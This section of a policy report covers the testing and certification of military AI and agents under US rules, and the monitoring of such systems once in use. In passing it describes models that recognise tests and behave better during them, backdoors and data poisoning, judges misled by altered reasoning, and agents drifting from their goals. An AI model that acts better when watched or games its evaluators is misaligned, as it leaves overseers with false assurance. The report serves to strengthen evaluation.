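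## How much must be answered before the system is used?

A programme has to decide whether to use a model even if it can't be certain the model is free of tampering, or has tested it in only some of the conditions it will face. American rules specify who makes that decision and what kinds of evidence they need, but rarely how good the results have to be.

### The rules

Autonomous weapons that need senior review under Directive 3000.09 are reviewed twice, once before formal development and again before fielding. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both reviews. The under secretary for research and engineering joins them for the first, and the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment joins them for the second.

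Before development, the officials check that the weapon is designed to break off an engagement, or request input from its operator, if it can't finish within the intended time and area. They also check that there is a plan for testing it in realistic conditions, including possible enemy action. Before fielding, they need the test results, the demonstration that people can reprogram the weapon in time, and monitoring that will detect changes in the environment, the data inputs and how crews use the weapon.

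The fielding review therefore partly covers all three questions, but it has no numerical pass mark. The Department of Defense's 2023 directive requires a standard "consistent with the potential consequences" of an unintended engagement or of outside interference. It also lists minimum thresholds of risk and reliability among its research topics, so the department knew then that it lacked them.

Few weapons may ever reach these reviews. Human Rights Watch (2023) cites a Pentagon spokesperson who reportedly said in 2019 that no weapon had yet needed one. A Pentagon official told Breaking Defense (2023) that the policy also doesn't cover laboratory research or field experiments. But calling a weapon a prototype doesn't exempt it from review, because the directive counts any weapon in operational use as fielded. The White House's 90-day deadline for updating the directive passed in early September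 2026, so an evaluator should check which text is in force.

Manual 5000.101, the Department of Defense's *Operational Test and Evaluation and Live Fire Test and Evaluation* (2024), contains more detailed requirements. Pentagon manuals set out what testers must do, while guidebooks explain how, according to CSIAC (2025), a defence information centre. The manual distinguishes four datasets. Developers train the model on the first, tune it on the second and share the third with the testers. The developers never see the fourth, which shares no items with the others and must contain both familiar and unfamiliar examples. For the invented drone, that set might include snow images from a province the contractor never photographed.

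The manual also requires tests of how well a system survives enemy action to include data poisoning and evasion attacks. Testers must support ways of returning the system to an earlier version or a safer mode.

However, it excludes generative AI and reinforcement learning until test procedures for them mature. It therefore covers the drone's detector but not a language-model agent that reads the detections. Two newer documents, a guidebook on autonomous systems from the Department of Defense (2025) and a manual on cyber testing, deal with testing during development. Jamison (2026) reported the manual in March in *War Department Issues Cyber Developmental Test & Evaluation Manual*.

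### What changed in 2025 and 2026

The office that issued Manual 5000.101 has since lost about half its staff. In May 2025, Hegseth ordered it to shrink to 30 civilian and 15 military posts, in the Department of Defense's *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (2025). It previously had 82 civilians and 12 military staff, a defence official told DefenseScoop. Hegseth said he ordered the cuts because an internal review had found redundant work that no law required. He put the saving at $300 million a year, according to Bloomberg Government's *Hegseth Cuts Staff at Pentagon’s Independent Test Office* (2025).

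The office has since dropped nearly 100 programmes from its oversight list, War on the Rocks reports. Programmes that leave the list must still follow the manual, but the director no longer approves their operational test plans or their departures from the procedures. Congress may also see less. In August 2026 the Office of Senator Warren (2026) published a letter about a review of the test office by Congress's auditor, the Government Accountability Office. According to the letter, the law requires that Congress receive an unclassified version of any classified test report.

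The AI strategy of 9 January 2026 was one of three coordinated memoranda, according to Holland & Knight's *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* (2026). GovCIO Media reports that the strategy created a Barrier Removal Board, which meets monthly and can waive any non-statutory requirement that slows the delivery of AI. Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development* quotes Hegseth as saying that barriers in testing and contracting now count as "operational risks, not simply bureaucratic inconveniences".

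Limiting the board to waiving non-statutory requirements gives only partial protection. Congress requires the operational test office to exist, but the rules about withheld test data and attacks on the model are in a department manual, so the board's authority, on its face, would let it waive them for a particular programme. Directive 3000.09 is also department policy, although it has its own waiver procedure through the deputy secretary. An evaluator should ask for a written list of waived requirements, because anyone who reads the test report later may assume that the usual tests took place.

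According to War on the Rocks, the presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 repeats the strategy's target of adopting new frontier models within 30 days of release. It also orders standard testing methods and a reserve of outside technical experts, but it doesn't name an office responsible for assurance or direct any money to the work.

One way to test so many models quickly is to build one test system and use it for all of them. In March 2026 the Defense Innovation Unit, which brings commercial technology into the armed forces, asked companies to propose such a system by 24 March. Peck, a defence correspondent, reports that it should compare people alone, AI alone and the two together, reproduce network failures, and attack the models automatically. It would cover part of each of the three questions. But the attacks Peck mentions use adversarial prompts, which would be unlikely to find a backdoor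 with an unknown trigger. Months after the deadline, War on the Rocks still described the department as relying on vendors' benchmarks.

On 25 June the Department of War announced Agent Network, in which AI agents will continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and present commanders with options. The department promised "rigorous testing, operational evaluation and oversight", according to *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (Richard, Frase and colleagues, 2026). Neither of the main rules clearly applies to Agent Network. Directive 3000.09 covers only weapons, so it probably excludes software that advises a commander. The 2024 manual doesn't cover generative AI, on which most current agents depend.

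### Can existing tests support a claim about agents?

Richard and colleagues examined whether known methods could support such promises. They extracted 240 testing practices from 26 public documents on testing AI and autonomous systems, mainly from the US, the UK and NATO. They then worked out what each practice assumes about the system under test, and interviewed about a dozen specialists. They identified eight assumptions and argue that agents weaken all of them. The examples below apply these assumptions to the invented agent that reads the drone's detections, orders further passes and files reports.

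| What testers usually assume | Why it may fail for the agent |
|---|---|
| They can sort behaviour into classes and test a sample of each | Two orders for another pass look alike, but one takes the drone away from a convoy that needs it |
| They know which inputs the system will receive | The agent chooses which reports and sensors to consult |
| The connected tools and databases are known in advance | A neighbouring unit connects its own database after the test |
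| Repeated runs are independent samples of a stable process | The agent's notes from one run influence the next |
| Results stay valid until somebody declares a change | The agent's memory grows although its software stays the same |
| The goal is fixed | The agent starts to favour finding many vehicles over checking each one |
| A component's test results remain a reliable guide to its behaviour once it is part of a larger system | A route-planning agent that did well with accurate reports now receives the first agent's guesses |
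| A person can understand the system and stop it in time | Reports arrive faster than the officer can read them |

Richard and colleagues use a hypothetical system that assigns military units to illustrate the problem of sorting behaviour into classes. The system might move a maintenance unit between support areas or, an hour before the main attack, move the unit protecting it. A tester who puts both moves in the class "reassign a unit" and samples only one could miss the dangerous one.

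In one cited experiment, an attacker who combined two models obtained unsafe outputs 43 percent of the time, while either model alone produced them less than 3 percent of the time. The experiment did not involve a military command system, but it shows that safe results for each component may not carry over to the whole system.

Richard and colleagues conclude that the public record can't support a broad claim such as "the agent gives commanders reliable advice". It may support narrower ones, provided that the methods behind them mature. For the invented agent, these could be:

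- it recommends bridges only in one brigade's sector, using four named data sources;
- testers can recognise an unsafe plan from the agent's intermediate steps, even when its final recommendation looks acceptable;
- conventional software blocks any order to a drone that has no recorded approval;
- in 50 runs from the same starting point, it recommends the same bridge at least 45 times.

All four could be true while the agent consistently recommends the wrong bridge. A commander would know more about what the agent can't do, but would still have to judge its advice.

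Human staff officers also vary, remember and reinterpret their orders. Armies manage this with training and supervision, but they have long experience of how officers fail, and one officer's bad habit doesn't appear in every headquarters at once. Richard and colleagues warn that AI systems built on the same one or two models can fail together for the same reason.

These weaknesses were inferred from documents and from the properties of agents, without testing any agent, and classified programmes may already have solved some of them. Many of the remedies come from preprints, and nobody has validated them in military command.

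### Why evidence needs an expiry date

Forces normally retest a system after somebody declares a change. Richard and colleagues describe a hypothetical agent that maintains a picture of the ships in an area and passes it from one watch to the next. It also passes on its own inferences, without marking which items somebody observed. After some weeks its behaviour depends on material that didn't exist during the test. Since nobody has changed the software, nothing prompts a retest.

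Suppliers can change a model's behaviour without changing its weights. In 2025 xAI's chatbot Grok praised Hitler. In DefenseScoop's *Experts worry about transparency, unforeseen risks as DOD forges ahead*, Khlaaf attributes this to the developers' update of its system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before a user's question. A rule that required retesting only for new weights would not have covered that update.

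An evaluator can set an expiry date by estimating how quickly evidence loses its value. Let q be the chance that something changes enough in a given week to invalidate the test results. If the weeks are independent, the chance that the results still hold after t weeks is

(1 − q)ᵗ.

If q is 2 percent, the chance that the evidence is still valid falls to 80 percent after 11 weeks and 59 percent after half a year. A force that wants to keep that chance at 80 percent or higher would therefore retest every 11 weeks. Nobody knows q exactly, but a programme can estimate it from how often earlier versions needed correction. Some events should invalidate the evidence at once, such as a new sensor, a new data source, a move to another region or the loss of a drone to the enemy.

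Testers can also look for undeclared changes. Richard and colleagues suggest keeping a frozen copy of the agent as it was when it passed its tests, and periodically giving that copy a sample of the fielded agent's inputs. If two runs of the frozen copy disagree on 5 percent of inputs because of ordinary randomness, but the fielded agent disagrees with it on 20 percent, something has changed, and the testers should find out whether the agent has learned something useful or gone wrong. The copy has to stay frozen because a monitor whose baseline keeps updating can miss a slow decline.

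The 30-day target makes this harder. Suppose a supplier releases a new model every 60 days, the force adopts each one 30 days after release, and thorough testing takes 90 days from release. The force would then get the results on the day it replaces the model. To have the results available for at least half of each model's time in service, it would have to finish testing within 60 days or skip some releases. Having a test system ready before the release could shorten testing, which is the best argument for the shared system that the Defense Innovation Unit wants.

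An expiry date doesn't help if the results were misleading from the start. Language models can sometimes tell when they are being tested, and researchers have observed some models behaving better when they do, though there is little public evidence about military tasks. Suppose a model behaves badly in 5 percent of real uses, but recognises 80 percent of test cases and behaves well in all of those. The test would show a failure rate of 1 percent, and adding more cases of the same kind would only give a more precise estimate of that wrong figure. Testers can reduce the problem by using recorded requests from real work and comparing the results with the model's behaviour in ordinary use.

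### Six thousand runs in thirty days

By the 3 / n rule, 300 runs without a failure put an upper bound of about 1 percent on the failure rate. Establishing that bound separately for each of 20 conditions takes 6,000 runs, or 200 a day for 30 days.

A detector that processes recorded video can easily complete 200 runs a day. If each run is a live 20-minute flight, 200 runs take about 67 flight hours, or almost ten hours a day for each of seven drones. For an agent, checking the results may take the most work. A specialist who spends 15 minutes on each transcript can check 32 in an eight-hour day, so checking 200 a day would take more than six specialists.

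Another language model could judge the transcripts instead, but Richard and colleagues cite a study in which changing an agent's stated reasoning, but not its actions, raised the judge's false positives by up to 90 percent. They recommend such judges for exploration and sorting cases rather than for certification.

Requiring no failures at all would also reject good systems. If the true failure rate is 0.1 percent in every condition, a tenth of the limit, the chance of 6,000 clean runs is

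0.999⁶⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.25 percent.

Allowing one failure per condition raises the number of runs needed for the same bound to about 475 per condition, or 9,500 in total. This system still has only about an 18 percent chance of passing. The evaluator therefore has to decide before the test how many failures are acceptable and what happens after one. If the developer fixes the fault halfway through, the earlier runs will have tested an older version of the system.

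A programme can reduce the amount of testing by requiring the strongest evidence only where an error would do the most harm. It might require 300 clean runs in each of the five most dangerous conditions and 60 in each of the other 15. That makes 2,400 runs, or 80 a day, but the bound for the 15 less dangerous conditions is weaker, at 5 percent.

Changing test-safety rules could also help. CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, recommends adapting them to AI-enabled and autonomous systems, because no crew is aboard an uncrewed vehicle when it fails. Testers could then fly more often and accept losing some drones, though people on the ground would still need protection.

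### What the evaluator needs to see

How much a test can establish depends on what the supplier hands over.

| Available to the evaluator | What it makes possible | What is still missing |
|---|---|---|
| The ability to query the model | Tests of accuracy, recovery and black-box attacks | The steps behind an agent's answer, white-box attacks |
| Detailed logs | Tracing a failure to a particular step, replaying a mission | White-box attacks, scans of the weights |
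| The weights | White-box attacks, scans for backdoors, keeping an exact copy | A reliable account of what the model learned from |
| The training data | Identifying unfamiliar conditions, looking for poisoned items | Evidence of how the system performs in use |

Manual 5000.101 requires programme managers to give test organisations access to training data and technical specifications. It also directs testers to help write contracts that provide the model's design, its trained parameters and its training methods. A force can reasonably demand this from a contractor that builds a detector to order, if it does so before signing the contract.

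Suppliers of general-purpose models are less likely to agree. In 2025 the CDAO gave Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. Anthropic told DefenseScoop that it did not share its weights, and the other three didn't respond. Jack Shanahan, a retired general who was the first head of the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, said that access to the weights would let the government do much more than access to the model alone. When DefenseScoop asked about vetting, a defence official referred to risk management practices and declined to elaborate, so it is unclear how much testing the CDAO had done.

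Suppliers have good reasons to refuse to hand over a model's weights. The weights are their most valuable property, and an opponent could steal any extra copy. A contract could let evaluators run white-box attacks on the supplier's premises without taking a copy, or have the supplier run them while evaluators watch. It should also specify the version in use and require notice before any change to the weights or the system prompt. If the supplier refuses all of this, the evaluator can still report black-box results, but can't claim that the model would withstand an opponent who has the weights.

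Logs cost the supplier less, and they matter most for agents. Richard and colleagues describe tools that record every response an agent receives from its model, its software tools and its data sources. Testers can then replay a failed mission with the recorded responses in place of live ones. To find which item in the agent's memory caused a change in behaviour, they also need a record of where each item came from, made when the agent stored it. Developers rarely keep such records, and nobody can reliably add them after a failure, so the contract has to require them from the beginning.

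The department has recently used its bargaining power instead to oppose vendors' limits on how their AI is used. According to War on the Rocks, it disputed Anthropic's limits on autonomous warfare and domestic surveillance, and the June presidential memorandum ordered an end to contracts with companies that impose such limits. The article argues that this favours vendors with fewer restrictions while the department cannot independently verify what any vendor delivers. It also reports that the department often lacks the right, under its vendor contracts, to train AI on data from its own operations. If a contract similarly limits its access to logs, investigators could lack the evidence they need after an accident.

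### What waiting costs, and what early use costs

The strongest public example of the benefits of early use is Operation Epic Fury, a recent American campaign. War on the Rocks reports that Central Command used Anthropic's Claude, through the Maven Smart System, to generate and prioritise about 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. This was more than double the tempo of the opening phase of the 2003 invasion of Iraq. A force that waited for complete test results would not have had this capability.

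These figures measure speed, and there is much less public evidence about accuracy. In evaluations with the 18th Airborne Corps in 2024, Maven identified objects correctly 60 percent of the time and human analysts 84 percent. At those rates, Maven would make 400 errors on 1,000 objects and the analysts 160. The system may have improved since then, and an identification error doesn't become a wrong strike if somebody catches it. But checking 1,000 targets for five minutes each takes 83 hours of work, so keeping up with the system requires either many reviewers or quick checks.

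Delay can lead to deaths too. Auto GCAS, the F-16's ground-collision avoidance system, has saved roughly one pilot a year, so fielding it a year later might have meant about one more death. Cutting its testing could also have led to deaths, if false pull-ups had made pilots turn it off.

Banning a system until testing is finished may also not stop people from using it. Shanahan told DefenseScoop that people in the Pentagon were already using commercial models without permission. Unofficial use has none of the protections of a test and leaves evaluators with no record of what went wrong.

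Besides slow security authorisations and clearances, accrediting computing facilities causes delays unrelated to testing. Pentagon facilities take 6 to 18 months to accredit, and classified or complex ones take more than two years, according to War on the Rocks. The department missed its own July 2026 deadline for the first demonstrations of its priority AI projects, six months after it gave the board power to waive requirements. The article doesn't include the reason, but the missed deadline is some evidence that waivers alone don't produce working systems.

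A simple calculation shows what an argument about delay depends on. Let b be the expected benefit of having the system for a week, and t the length of the test in weeks. Let q now be the chance that the system has a serious flaw, s the chance that the test finds it, and H the harm the flaw would do before anyone corrected it in service. Waiting is worthwhile if

q · s · H > b · t.

Suppose the invented drone saves one vehicle a week on average. There is a 20 percent chance that it has a flaw that would cause the loss of 30 vehicles, and the test would find the flaw 70 percent of the time. Testing then avoids an expected loss of 0.2 × 0.7 × 30 = 4.2 vehicles, so the test is worthwhile if it takes four weeks but not if it takes five. If the flaw would cause the loss of 100 vehicles, even a three-month test would be worthwhile. People who agree about the drone's benefits can still reach opposite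 conclusions because they disagree about q and H, and nobody has good evidence for either before testing.

Limited use can improve the trade-off, because the crew gets part of the benefit while a flaw does much less harm. The staged certification Porter and colleagues propose is one example. Field experiments are another option. The drone-boat collision off California in 2025 happened during a test, when nobody was relying on the boats in combat.

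### What monitoring can answer in time

Monitoring in use can answer some questions better than any test, because it covers the conditions that actually occur. How much harm happens first depends on how often people notice a failure. If crews notice each failure with probability r, independently of the others, the average number of failures up to and including the first one they notice is

1 / r.

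If operators of an image-labelling system notice one failure in ten, an average of ten will have happened by the time of the first report. A lower failure rate delays the report but doesn't change that number. Ten wrong labels on archive footage do little harm, but labelling ten ambulances as military trucks could be a catastrophe, so an evaluator needs evidence about that error before the system is used on an armed drone.

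| Question | What monitoring can show in time | What it may show too late |
|---|---|---|
| Unfamiliar conditions | A gradual change in terrain or vehicle types, and common errors that crews can check | A rare error with irreversible consequences |
| Recovery | The length of ordinary interruptions, and how long repairs take | Whether the backup works in the first real emergency |
| Adversary with access | Crude attacks that the opponent repeats | A backdoor or paint pattern that the opponent saves for an offensive |

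Months without an incident are weaker evidence about adversaries than about recovery from failure or unfamiliar conditions, so a red team has to attack the system before it is fielded and again when the results are out of date.

Records of human approval can mislead too. Richard and colleagues point out that officers approve more of a system's recommendations when it becomes more reliable, but also when approval becomes routine, so an approval rate of 99 percent could result from either. They recommend recording each rejection and the reason for it. Adding known errors to the recommendations, as in the test of the officer choosing a bridge, would show whether people are still checking.

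Monitoring is useful only if somebody acts on the results. Richard and colleagues consider it an open question how much a system's behaviour should change before a force retests or withdraws it. A programme can still set a provisional threshold before fielding and name the person who will enforce it. Suppose the drone normally mislabels 5 percent of vehicles, and an analyst checks 100 randomly chosen labels every day. A rule that suspends the detector after more than ten errors in a day would cause a false alarm on about one day in 90. If the error rate rose to 15 percent, the rule would have about a 90 percent chance of suspending the detector on the first day.
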